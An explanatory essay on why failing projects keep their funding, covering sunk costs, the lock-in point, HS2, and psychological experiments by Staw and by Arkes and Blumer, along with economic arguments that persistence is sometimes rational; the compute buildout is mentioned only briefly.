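# Why failing projects keep their funding, and whether AI buildouts would be hard to stop

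## When finishing a bad project pays better than stopping it

Governments and companies often keep paying for a project after they learn that it will cost more, or deliver less, than promised. Researchers have studied why this happens with railways, waterways, airliners and a world's fair, and the same question now arises for the compute buildout, the construction of data centers, chips and power supply for training and running AI models. Cost overruns are common. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier research in which 86% of the transport projects ran over budget, with an average overrun of 28%. It is harder to explain why decision-makers continue once they know about the problems.

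Researchers give three main explanations for why failing projects keep their funding. First, people are bad at cutting their losses, and the money they have already spent makes them want to spend more. Second, finishing is often the reasonable choice, because after heavy spending the remaining cost may be small compared with the benefit. Third, promoters win approval with low estimates and then make cancellation costly. All three can be true of the same project, and telling them apart takes a few definitions and a little algebra.

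### Terms

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover. The sunk-cost effect is a greater willingness to continue because of that spending, when the future costs and benefits are the same. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, described the effect as a greater tendency to continue after an investment, and added that the investment ought not to matter. The definition has to specify equal future costs and benefits because spending on a project usually brings it closer to completion. An unbiased person would be keener to finish a bridge that lacks only its railings than one that exists only on paper.

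Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing, whatever the reason. Escalation need not be an error, though many writers treat it as one by definition. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) presents a simulation of project funding that produces escalation without any decision error.

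Lock-in is a state in which decision-makers can no longer stop a project at a cost they will accept. Under this definition, a locked-in project can still be worth finishing. Cantarelli and colleagues instead define lock-in as over-commitment to an ineffective course of action, so for them it is always harmful. They list "entrapment" and the sunk-cost effect as other names for much the same process.

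A low-balled approval is a decision to go ahead with a project based on a cost estimate well below the likely cost. Forecasters may be too optimistic, or they may understate the cost on purpose to get the project approved. Scholars disagree about how much each contributes to low estimates, but in both cases the government or company starts a project it might have rejected at its true cost.

### Comparing only what lies ahead

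The standard rule for a half-finished project is to compare the future costs and benefits of continuing with those of stopping, and to ignore past spending. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, states that sunk costs "should not affect decisions about what to do next". It adds that resources a project has already paid for may still have another use or a buyer, and that an appraisal should count what the owner gives up by keeping them in the project.

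Corporate finance has the same rule, which Statman and Caldwell (1987) set out in *Applying Behavioral Finance to Capital Budgeting*. A manager should compare the present value (the worth today of money that arrives later) of the cash flows from terminating today with that of the cash flows from continuing for at least one more period, and choose the larger. They call this economic accounting. In what they call mental accounting, the manager counts earlier losses as part of the new decision and tries to win them back.

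In a simple example, a government approves a tunnel that it expects to cost 100 and bring benefits of 150. The true cost is 250. Had the government known this, it would have refused, because the project as a whole loses 100. But it finds out only after spending 120, when it has 130 left to pay for a tunnel worth 150. Finishing therefore gains 20, while stopping gains nothing, assuming that nobody would buy the half-built tunnel and nobody is owed compensation.

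Over the life of the project, finishing the tunnel leaves the government 100 worse off and stopping leaves it 120 worse off. A level-headed official who had just inherited the tunnel would therefore finish it. Continuing at two and a half times the budget does not by itself prove a mistake, though stubbornness or a cover-up could still be involved.

### The lock-in point

Let B be the benefit of the finished project, C its true total cost and S the spending so far. Let V be the salvage value, which is what the assets would fetch if sold or put to another use, and T the termination cost, which is what the owner must pay in order to stop: contract penalties, lease obligations, restoring the site. Finishing yields the benefit minus the remaining cost. Stopping yields the salvage value minus the termination cost. Finishing therefore wins when

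B − (C − S) > V − T

and solving for S gives the lock-in point, the amount of spending beyond which finishing pays better than stopping:

S* = C − B + V − T

For the tunnel, S* is 250 − 150 = 100. The table shows how S* changes with the circumstances if the benefit stays at 150.

| True cost | Salvage value | Termination cost | Lock-in point | Share of true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40% |
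| 250 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 28% |
| 250 | 40 | 0 | 140 | 56% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25% |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 62.5% |

Termination costs make the lock-in point earlier, and salvage value makes it later. With 120 spent and a salvage value of 40, the tunnel's owner should stop, because selling brings in 40 and finishing gains only 20. The last two rows show that a slightly bad project passes its lock-in point early, while a terrible one remains worth stopping for most of its construction.

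The tunnel's lock-in point also equals its approved budget. If the government notices the overrun only when the approved money runs out, stopping is no longer the better choice. With no salvage value or termination cost, any bad project reaches its lock-in point by the time the approved money runs out, provided its true cost is no more than the approved estimate plus the benefit. For example, suppose a project with an approved cost of 100 and a benefit of 110 overruns by 28%, the average that Cantarelli and colleagues cite. It really costs 128 and should never have begun, but once more than 18 has been spent, finishing pays better than stopping.

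Promoters can also see that finishing a project may pay better than stopping it once enough has been built. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time of any challenge there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, gave the name "front loading" to the related habit of starting a program with a little money while playing down its future cost.

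Heavy spending does not always lead to lock-in, however. In 1981 Lockheed ended its L-1011 airliner program, which had nearly bankrupted the company, and Statman and Caldwell report that Lockheed's share price rose 18% the day after the announcement. Investors evidently thought stopping was worth more than continuing. Past spending reduces the remaining cost of an airliner program much less than that of a tunnel, because a tunnel is built once, while every new aircraft needs more money.

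### What the formula leaves out

Unlike in the tunnel example, a real project's figures are uncertain, and its costs and benefits arrive at different times. At the British government's discount rate of 3.5% a year, 150 arriving in five years is worth about 126 today. If the government had to pay the remaining 130 now and wait five years for the benefit, it should stop, even though the benefit exceeds the remaining cost before discounting.

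Estimates that were wrong once may be wrong again. Suppose the tunnel will really cost 300, but officials who have spent 120 still expect it to cost 250. They continue, because by their figures another 130 will bring a benefit of 150. After spending 250, they learn that they need another 50, and finishing is clearly worth it for a benefit of 150. They end up losing 150, when stopping at 120 would have lost them 120. Each decision was sensible given the estimate they had, but the estimate of 250 was too low.

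The cost of terminating a project can differ between the agency responsible and the country as a whole. HM Treasury classes penalties as transfers, which do not in themselves make society richer or poorer because the recipient gains exactly what the payer loses. If the tunnel's termination cost of 30 is entirely a penalty, the agency that must pay it reaches its lock-in point at 70, while the country's remains at 100. Once 80 has been spent, finishing leaves the agency 10 better off than stopping would, but the country 20 worse off.

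Stopping a project can cause harm beyond the direct expense. In *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, Bowen and Radzicki (1991) proposed comparing the expected benefits and costs of completing a project with those of stopping it, which is close to the formula above. Their case was Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, whose planned cost grew from $78 million to $802 million. In April 1984 its chairman, Jim Pattison, recommended cancelling unless the building unions quickly accepted a settlement. He estimated that closing would mean writing off about $80 million and facing some lawsuits, while carrying on to the end of 1985 would cost about $950 million. He conceded that cancelling would be an international embarrassment and would hurt investment in the province for years.

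Lawsuits, embarrassment and lost investment all belong in T, the cost of stopping, however hard they are to price. A write-off mostly records money already spent, and to that extent it should not affect the decision. Bowen and Radzicki include sunk costs in the cost of stopping because they are modeling what a decision-maker perceives. That may describe behavior correctly, but using it to guide decisions would treat past spending as a reason to continue. So little of Expo's total cost was sunk in 1984 that the case for holding the fair had to rest on its benefits.

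### Three questions about one railway

The formula separates three questions that people tend to confuse in public debate: whether a project should have started, whether its owner should finish it now, and whether past spending distorts that decision. High Speed 2 (HS2), the railway under construction between London and Birmingham, shows how the answers can differ.

The record on starting HS2 is poor. According to the National Audit Office's *DfT makes progress but must get reset of HS2 right this time*, the government's May 2026 estimate was £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion, around double the 2020 figure for the London to Birmingham route. The auditors blame changes of scope, inefficient delivery and an underestimate of the time needed. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had concluded in 2024 that the total costs of this first phase alone would significantly outweigh its benefits, according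 to its *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026). That verdict concerns the line that remained after ministers cancelled the northern leg, not the longer railway that earlier ministers had planned.

The government applied the rule described above and reached the opposite answer on finishing. The Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 HS2 Phase 1 decision to continue delivery following programme reset* (2026) excludes sunk costs, counts the cost of cancelling and of making good the sites, and finds that the benefits of continuing are likely to exceed 1.5 times the costs. This does not contradict the committee's verdict, because the appraisal leaves out the £46.8 billion the government had spent by March 2026, some of it on the northern leg.

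Whether finishing pays depends heavily on the termination cost. The Department for Transport's *Transport Secretary ends era of neglect on HS2 with thorough reset* announced that cancelling could cost as much as completing. If the termination cost T equals the remaining cost C − S, the two cancel in the formula, and finishing is better whenever the railway's benefit exceeds the salvage value of the land and works. That would be true of almost any usable railway. But the net cost of continuing would then be close to zero, making the benefit-cost ratio far higher than 1.5, so the announcement probably describes the top of a range of cancellation costs.

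HS2 Ltd, the company building the line, helped estimate what cancelling it would cost. In *HS2 cancellation cost advice* (2026), its chief executive, Mark Wild, reviewed the costs of cancellation and remediation to help officials compare cancelling with continuing. HS2 Ltd knows the contracts and the sites better than anyone, but it would have no railway to build if ministers cancelled.

It is much harder to establish whether past spending distorted the decision. An appraisal can leave out sunk costs while the ministers who read it still consider them. Politicians' public statements are weak evidence either way. In 1981, when Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a large canal project in the American South, Senator Sasser argued that terminating it so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". Arkes and Blumer rightly treat this as a sunk-cost argument, though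 they allow that the senators may have had other motives. A late stage of construction is also a good reason to finish if little remains to be spent.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it can be rational to take sunk costs into account, because past spending may carry information, affect a reputation or leave less money and time for other things. To isolate the sunk-cost effect, researchers need to compare people whose pasts differ but who face the same future choices. The first psychologists to look for the effect, including Barry Staw, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, had to create such situations in experiments.

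## The case that people fail to cut their losses

According to the psychological explanation, bad news about a project can lead its backers to invest more, especially those who approved the project. Stopping would mean admitting that the money was wasted, whereas investing more lets them keep believing that the first decision was sound. Psychologists have applied the idea to people who wait for a bus long after walking would have been quicker, couples who stay in unhappy relationships, and the American war in Vietnam.

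*Vicarious Entrapment*, a paper on escalation of commitment, cites the Long Island Lighting Company, which set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power plant for an estimated $70 million. The company continued despite overruns, regulatory setbacks and evidence that the plant made no economic sense. It spent more than $6 billion, and the plant never went into commercial operation. It is hard to tell from a case like this why the managers continued, and experiments can help explain it.

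### Staw's business students

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw, reported the experiment that began this line of research. Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice president of an invented company with falling earnings. Half of the students chose which of two divisions should get an extra $10 million for research and development, and briefly wrote down their reasons. The other half read that another financial officer had already made the choice.

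All the students then saw how the divisions had done over the next five years. For half of each group, the division that had received the money recovered while the other kept losing. The remaining students saw the reverse. Each student then divided another $20 million of research money between the divisions in any proportion. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars, that went to the division funded the first time.

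| Who made the first choice | Funded division then did well | Funded division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 9.18 | 13.07 |
| Another officer | 8.35 | 9.43 |

Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it nearly two-thirds of the new money. The other three groups gave the previously funded division a little less than half.

Giving a struggling division more money can be reasonable, since research funding might do more good there than in a thriving division. But that reason applied equally to the students who had inherited the choice of division, and they gave the struggling division $3.64 million less than the students who had made the choice themselves. The students who chose may have given more because they still believed in their division after five poor years, a kind of preference that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2009) proposed as a source of escalation.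 But such a preference should also raise the allocation after good results, and in that case the students who had made the choice gave only $0.83 million more.

Staw's experiment did not directly test the sunk-cost effect, though it is often cited as evidence of it. The company had spent the same $10 million in all four groups, and the experiment varied who was responsible for spending it.

### A plane that nobody needs

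Arkes and Blumer varied whether money had already been spent. In their best-known story, students imagined being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that conventional radar cannot detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling such a plane, which was much faster and far more economical. The students had to decide whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds. Other students read a version in which an employee proposed a new project of the same kind, with the same rival already on the market. In two further versions, students judged the decision from outside, as one facing a company called "Acme".

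| Version of the story | Still to spend | Would invest |
|---|---|---|
| You are president, plane 90% complete | $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You are president, nothing spent | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| You are president, nothing spent | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Acme's plane, 90% complete | $1 million | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Acme's plane, nothing spent | $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

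These differences are large, but the stories do not quite isolate the sunk-cost effect, because no pair offers the same plane for the same remaining cost. For the same last $1 million, one president gets a $10 million plane and the other gets a $1 million plane, which might well be worse. Arkes and Blumer added the $10 million version to deal with this problem. It makes the two planes comparable, but the president with the new proposal has ten times as much left to pay.

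The flaw matters because the students did not think the plane was worthless, although the rival's superiority suggests it was. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100, the average was 41 for the nearly finished plane and 34 for the new proposal. At a 41% chance, spending the last $1 million pays off on average if a success would bring in more than about $2.4 million. At 34%, the figure is about $2.9 million. These thresholds are too close for a difference in optimism to explain much of the gap between 85% and 17%. Arkes and Blumer also could not tell whether optimism led people to invest or the decision to invest made them optimistic.

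Their other famous experiment used real purchases. At the Ohio University theater, the ticket seller charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets the full $15, $2 less or $7 less, in random order. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who had bought as couples and counted the tickets that the rest used. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, in the same order, and the differences were no longer significant.

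All three groups held the same tickets to the same plays, so paying more seems to have made people go more often for about six months. The statistical support is modest, because each group had fewer than 20 people and the first-half differences are significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount, although people who got the larger discount had less to waste.

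A third result is weaker than it first appears. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, apparently because they had paid more for it. But when Arkes and Blumer told other students that they had won their choice of a free $100 trip to Michigan or a free $50 trip to Wisconsin, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. Some students in both versions may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

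### Four reasons to continue

Psychologists disagree about why people continue with failing projects. If the cause is a manager's pride, replacing the manager should solve the problem, but if it is a general dislike of waste, the new manager may feel that too.

Staw's explanation is self-justification, an idea based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. When a manager who considers herself competent learns that a project she chose is failing, she can lower her opinion of her judgment or decide that the project is sound and has only had a setback. It is easier to protect her self-image by believing the project is sound, and she acts on that belief by investing more. This process requires both a personal choice and bad news, the combination that produced the high allocation in Staw's table. Arkes and Blumer doubted that dissonance explained their own results.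 They pointed out that people in dissonance experiments come to like an unpleasant task, while poor investments usually cause distress.

Loss framing, an explanation that doesn't depend on wounded pride, comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as an account of how people choose between risks. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a firm has lost 100 on a project. If it stops, the loss of 100 is certain. It could instead spend another 50 on a final attempt, with a 30% chance of earning 150 and a 70% chance of earning nothing. The attempt earns 45 on average and costs 50, so the firm should stop.

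Now let a gain feel as good as its square root, and a loss feel as bad as twice its square root. This is a simple function with roughly the shape that the theory requires. A manager who counts from the start of the project compares these two values:

Stop: −2√100 = −20

Continue: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−2√150) ≈ −17.1

Continuing hurts less, so he makes the attempt. A manager who has written off the 100 and counts from today faces the same choice differently:

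Stop: 0

Continue: 0.3 × √100 + 0.7 × (−2√50) ≈ −6.9

With these numbers, the manager who counts from the start will make the attempt if its chance of success is above about 18%, although it pays off on average only above 33%. The manager who counts from today stops unless the chance is at least 59%. Prospect theory also includes a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that are sure to happen. Arkes and Blumer argued that this makes stopping look even worse, because stopping makes the loss certain.

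The same curve can produce a sunk-cost effect without any gamble. The economist Richard Thaler gave the example of a man who has paid for a football ticket and then sees a snowstorm begin. Suppose the ticket cost $12, the storm is as unpleasant as losing $4, and the game is just pleasant enough to make up for the storm. Someone with a free ticket would be indifferent between going and staying home, since the game's pleasure of 4 cancels the storm's pain of 2√4. The man who paid feels 4 − 2√16 = −4 if he goes and −2√12 ≈ −6.9 if he stays home. He goes because the storm adds less pain on top of a $12 loss than it would alone.

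Arkes and Blumer thought that prospect theory described this behavior well but did not explain why people find sure losses so painful. They proposed that people do not want to appear wasteful. In one test, students imagined having cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, when they could eat only one. Most of the 89 students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 dinner. There was nothing to win back and nobody had made a poor decision, so waste aversion fits better than the other explanations. But the students gave up nothing by choosing the more expensive dinner, and someone might use price to break a tie but not give up something valuable because of money already spent.

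Arkes and Blumer's printing-press story tested whether dislike of waste would lead people to turn down a bargain. The reader owns a printing company and has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offers a computerized press for $10,000 that is 50% faster than the reader's current press and costs about half as much to run. Of the students who had bought trucks in the story, 49 of 64 (77%) would buy the competitor's press. Of those who had just bought a press, only 43 of 81 (53%) would, and some explained that they already had a good, new and expensive one. Because the offer was described relative to the current press, the competitor's press would be faster in absolute terms for owners who had just modernized, but Arkes and Blumer got the same result after removing that difference. Here a past purchase made people less willing to spend, whereas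 accounts of escalation usually concern people who spend too much.

Finally, people may want to finish whatever is nearly done. The plane was 90% complete, so the story doesn't separate the effect of past spending from the effect of progress. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied the two separately and found that willingness to continue rose with the degree of completion, while the amount already spent had no effect. Favoring the more complete of two projects is a bias only when both have the same benefits and the same remaining cost. For example, a $10 million project that is 90% complete and a $1.25 million project that is 20% complete both need another $1 million. If the finished products would be equally valuable, their owners should be equally willing to spend it.

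### Whether a newcomer would also continue

The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about someone who takes over a failing project that another person chose. The table lists each explanation's prediction and a result that would favor that explanation over the others.

| Explanation | Would a newcomer continue? | A result that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Less readily than the person who chose the project | Responsibility matters more after bad results than after good ones |
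| Loss framing | Yes, if the newcomer counts from the start of the project | People take long odds to win back everything but refuse safer bets that win back a little |
| Waste aversion | Yes, if stopping still looks wasteful | People turn down a bargain that would make an earlier purchase redundant |
| Near completion | Yes, as readily as anyone | With equal sums spent, people prefer the project that is further along |

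The firm that had lost 100 illustrates the prediction about odds. A different attempt, also costing 50, might have a 90% chance of earning 50. Its average earnings are again 45, but even success would recover only the 50 spent on it, not the original loss. The manager who counts from the start would value this attempt at about −20.4, compared with −20 for stopping, so he would refuse the safer bet after accepting the riskier one.

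In Staw's experiment, the newcomers divided the money almost evenly, as self-justification would suggest. In Arkes and Blumer's, readers who judged Acme's plane from outside were less willing to finish it than readers who played the president, but 64% of them would still do so, compared with 5% when Acme had spent nothing. Most of the effect therefore remained when readers had no personal role in the decision. Arkes and Blumer called the evidence about personal involvement equivocal, because changing the ski trip from a purchase to a prize had made no significant difference.

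Other research also suggests that people can escalate without being responsible for the decision. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reports an experiment in which 257 undergraduates escalated more when they were responsible for the decision and when the results were bad, but neither condition was necessary. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) describes Christopher Olivola's research on other people's sunk costs, in which participants were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A successor might likewise keep a project going out of respect for a predecessor's effort.

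The responsibility effect has also been hard to reproduce. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition in which Staw's students chose a division that then did badly, and found no escalation. Some of their participants cut the division's funding, and the rest split the money about equally.

Białek and his colleagues repeated all four conditions with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than Staw had. Participants gave more money to successful divisions than to failing ones, and it made no detectable difference whether they had made the first choice themselves. The sample was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. However, Staw's students had to write down reasons for their first choice, and the replication dropped this step because writing improves memory and could confuse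 the result. If people keep investing to justify themselves, the omission might matter a good deal, since someone who has argued for a decision on paper has more to defend.

More recent work has not settled the matter. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online index of replications, lists the failed Polish replication and a mixed result by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment that partly supported Staw's findings. Personal responsibility probably increases escalation in some circumstances, but the size of the effect in Staw's original experiment is a poor guide to what a typical manager would do.

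### Staw's wider model and Brockner's review

Staw soon expanded his explanation beyond self-justification. In *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action* (1981), he described four influences on whether people continue. The first is the motivation to justify earlier decisions, which grows with responsibility for bad results and includes both the wish to feel competent and the wish to look competent to others. The second is norms that favor consistency, such as the belief that a good leader stays the course. The third and fourth are forecasts that any sensible investor would make: how likely future success is and how much it would be worth.

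The model separates a manager's wish to justify a past decision from the manager's estimate of the chance and value of future success. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, since wanting to have been right can raise a person's estimate of the odds. The higher success ratings for the nearly finished plane are consistent with this but do not prove it.

The part about norms gave escalation a cause outside the individual. For *Commitment in an Experimenting Society* (1980), Staw and Jerry Ross had asked people to rate administrators who either held to one policy or switched between several, with good or bad results at the end. The raters thought most highly of the administrator who held to one policy and eventually succeeded. A manager who knows this has a reason to continue even without making any mistake about money. Quitting early means certain criticism, while persisting offers some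 chance of becoming the leader who refused to give up, whether or not the company gains.

By the early 1990s critics had proposed several alternatives to self-justification. Glen Whyte argued in 1986 that prospect theory explained escalation better, partly because people can escalate even when they weren't responsible for the first decision. Joel Brockner, a psychologist who had run escalation experiments himself, reviewed the dispute in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (1992). He concluded that people escalate at least partly because they are unwilling to admit that earlier spending was in vain. He found little evidence that theories meant to replace self-justification did better, but he expected theories meant to supplement it to help explain escalation more fully.

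Brockner's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence he had, but his idea of combining the theories has held up better than his view that self-justification is central. The responsibility effect is less reliable than it seemed in 1992, and the results with outsiders and newcomers show that people can want to continue a project even when they have no decision of their own to defend. Any of the four mechanisms might operate in one failing project. The director who approved it may be protecting a reputation, the finance office may hope to break even, and the engineers may just want to finish.

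### Students with nothing at stake

Most of this evidence comes from students answering questions about invented companies. They lose nothing by wasting imaginary money or answering carelessly. They may also fill gaps in a story with sensible assumptions. For example, some students asked whether to finish a plane that is 90% complete may assume that the company could sell the technology or learn from it, though neither possibility is in the story.

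Carelessness alone would not produce the pattern Arkes and Blumer found, because students answering at random would not favor the nearly finished plane over the new one so strongly. Białek and colleagues checked for indifference by counting participants who split the money exactly in half, the easiest answer to give. Only 11% did, and leaving them out hardly changed the results.

Lack of training does not fully explain the pattern either. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester. A third of them chose the more expensive trip, about the same share as among psychology students, whether or not those students had taken an economics course. The test is weaker than it looks, because the free-trip result suggests that many of these choices may not have depended on past spending.

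Some of the evidence comes from outside the classroom. The theater customers had spent their own money and did not know they were being studied. Later experiments that paid participants according to their choices have had mixed results, so studies of hypothetical choices may not be a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

Real managers could be more or less likely than students to keep funding a failing project. They lose more by funding a failure, and they have accountants and boards to question them. But their careers depend on looking right, and they may have defended the project in public for years, which a questionnaire can't reproduce. In Staw and Ross's study of administrators, which included practicing managers as well as business and psychology undergraduates, the managers gave the most credit for sticking to one policy and the psychology students gave the least.

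## The case that persistence is often reasonable

Arkes and Blumer tried to vary a project's past spending while keeping its prospects the same, but managers rarely face such a simple choice. McAfee and colleagues therefore argue that reacting to sunk costs is rational in a broad range of situations. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who quotes their paper at length in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, goes further and doubts that the fallacy does individuals much harm.

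Some arguments for persisting give a project's owner a good reason to continue, while others only explain why a manager continues when the people paying would be better off if she stopped.

### Learning from what a project has cost

Suppose nobody knows how much money a project will need. Its hazard is the chance that the next installment completes it, given that the earlier ones did not. McAfee and colleagues point out that a rational owner should take past spending into account unless the hazard stays exactly constant as the money goes in, which is a rather special case.

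Imagine three projects that are each worth 50 when complete, and whose owners pay in installments of 10. A tunnel crew faces rock between one and ten sections thick, with every thickness equally likely, and each installment clears one section. A laboratory tests chemical compounds, and each installment has a 25% chance of finding one that works, however many have already failed. An inventor has an idea that is equally likely to be sound or hopeless. Each installment has a 50% chance of producing a working machine if the idea is sound, and no chance if it is hopeless.

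| Spent without success | Chance that the next 10 completes the tunnel | Chance for the laboratory | Chance for the inventor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% | 17% |
| 20 | 13% | 25% | 10% |
| 30 | 14% | 25% | 6% |
| 50 | 20% | 25% | 2% |

The tunnel will cost 55 on average, so nobody should start it for a benefit of 50. But a crew that has dug two sections without breaking through has at most eight to go, at an average remaining cost of 45, so it should continue. The laboratory will need another 40 on average whether it has spent nothing or 500, so it should keep going. The inventor should pay 10 for a first attempt, because a 25% chance of earning 50 is worth 12.5. If that attempt fails, a second is worth only about 8, so the inventor should stop.

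Past spending can matter, but it is not always a reason to persist. For the inventor, money spent without success is a reason to give up, which is the opposite of the sunk-cost effect. Large construction projects resemble both the tunnel and the invention, because each finished mile leaves fewer to build, while each overrun makes it more likely that the remaining estimates are also too low.

*Visions and Mirages*, an essay on an online forum about rationality, describes how someone who compares only future costs with future benefits can end up never deciding to stop. At every stage this person discovers a step that nobody foresaw, and after putting in twice the planned effort still has as much work left as at the start. The remaining cost always looks acceptable, so the project continues. The person can avoid this by treating the past as evidence about the forecasts, since a manager whose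 last six forecasts were wrong has little reason to trust the seventh. If another 10 is supposed to finish a project worth 15, spending it is worthwhile only if the forecast has at least a two-thirds chance of being right.

People may also use past spending to fill gaps in their memory. In Baliga and Ely's *Mnemonomics* (2011), an investor who has forgotten why a project looked attractive infers from its high initial cost that the reasons must have been good. Their experiment gave the theory some support. Participants with limited memory were more willing to complete a project when its initial cost had been high, and the tendency reversed when memory was not limited. But the inference is only as reliable as the original decision. If a project was approved on a low-balled estimate, heavy spending may only reflect that bad estimate.

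McAfee and colleagues also mention people who succeeded because they refused to give up. Columbus sailed on when his crew wanted to turn back, and Jeff Bezos kept Amazon going in 2001, when it lost $1.4 billion. But these cases are famous because they ended well. To show that persistence works, someone would also have to count the explorers and founders who persisted in the same position and failed.

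### Paying to find out

A project that looks like a loser can be worth continuing for one more stage, if that stage shows what the rest will cost. Suppose a project will bring a benefit of 150, and paying 20 for a trial section reveals whether the remaining cost is 60 or 240. Both are equally likely, so the average is 150. The result of paying the 20 depends on what the owner does next:

Finish whatever the trial shows: −20 + 150 − 150 = −20

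Finish only if the remaining cost is 60: −20 + ½ × (150 − 60) + ½ × 0 = 25

Stopping immediately yields nothing, so the owner should pay for the trial and then decide. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value", and here it is 45.

The option to continue a project is worth more when its outcome is more uncertain. If the remaining cost were either 130 or 170, the average would be the same, but paying for the trial and then deciding would lose 10. McAfee and colleagues conclude that a manager who has just suffered a large loss may reasonably infer that the project's returns vary widely, which makes the option to continue more valuable.

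The calculation also assumes that the owner would stop after bad news. If p is the probability that the owner finishes the project even after learning that the remaining cost is 240, the expected gain is 25 − 45p, which is negative once p exceeds about 56%. An organization that rarely cancels projects should therefore be wary of paying for trials, and a manager who asks for money to "find out more" should be able to name the result that would end the project.

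Only some kinds of uncertainty justify more spending. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, the economist Robert Pindyck distinguishes technical uncertainty, which a firm can resolve only by doing the work, from uncertainty about the prices of labor and materials, which change whether or not the firm invests. A firm worried about the price of steel can pause and watch the market, unless stopping and restarting would be expensive.

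American nuclear plants show how hard it can be to tell option value from stubbornness. In the 1970s and 1980s, state commissions reviewed how utilities had managed their nuclear projects and denied many of them even partial recovery of construction costs. The economists Werner De Bondt and Anil Makhija took this as evidence that managers had thrown good money after bad. McAfee and colleagues reply that energy prices varied widely and restarting a closed plant would have been expensive, so keeping an unprofitable plant may have been worthwhile. Their reply is more convincing for a working reactor, which can become profitable as soon as prices rise, than for a half-built one that needs billions more dollars before it can operate.

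Past spending can also rule out the alternatives. Suppose a firm that cannot borrow has a budget of 200. Its current project needs another 60 and will bring in 80, while a new project would cost 100 and bring in 150. If the firm has spent 60, it has 140 left, which is not enough for both. It should switch, because the new project would gain 50 and the old one only 20. If it has spent 120, it has 80 left, so it cannot afford the new project and should finish the old one. The current project's remaining cost and benefit are the same in both cases, but the right decision differs. McAfee and colleagues make a similar argument about time, since people with little time left have less chance to recover an investment in something new. The budget argument is stronger for a small company than for a government that can borrow cheaply.

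### Who benefits from a reputation

McAfee and colleagues argue that a commitment to finishing projects, even those that have become unprofitable, can be valuable because it encourages partners to invest. Suppose a firm could spend 40 on a factory beside a planned railway, and the factory would earn 70 if the line opened and nothing if it did not. The firm should build only if it thinks the line has more than a 57% chance of opening, so a government that often abandons projects will struggle to attract such firms. If finishing one bad railway costs the public 20 but keeps partners for later projects from which the public gains 30, finishing is the better choice.

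Such a commitment is risky. Brian Weatherson's philosophy blog post *Sunk Costs* (2004) compares it to games of Chicken in which a driver does best by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. This can work well, but a small change in circumstances can make it a terrible strategy. A government may also be able to keep its partners' trust for less money by cancelling the project and compensating them.

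Managers who want to protect a reputation for good judgment can have a reason to continue a project that the public does not share. Suppose a minister learns that her project needs another 80 and will bring only 50, so finishing it would cost the public 30. If she cancels, voters learn this year that she backed a failure. If she continues, the project will open after she has left office, and she pays almost none of the 30. McAfee and colleagues cite several economic models in which rational managers keep investing to protect a reputation for ability, and they think this motive is especially strong among politicians.

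The minister is reasoning correctly about the costs and benefits to herself, so she may understand sunk costs perfectly and still continue the project. Economists call this conflict of interest an agency problem, because one person is deciding on behalf of others who want something different. A course on decision-making would not change her mind, but giving the decision to someone with nothing to hide might change the outcome.

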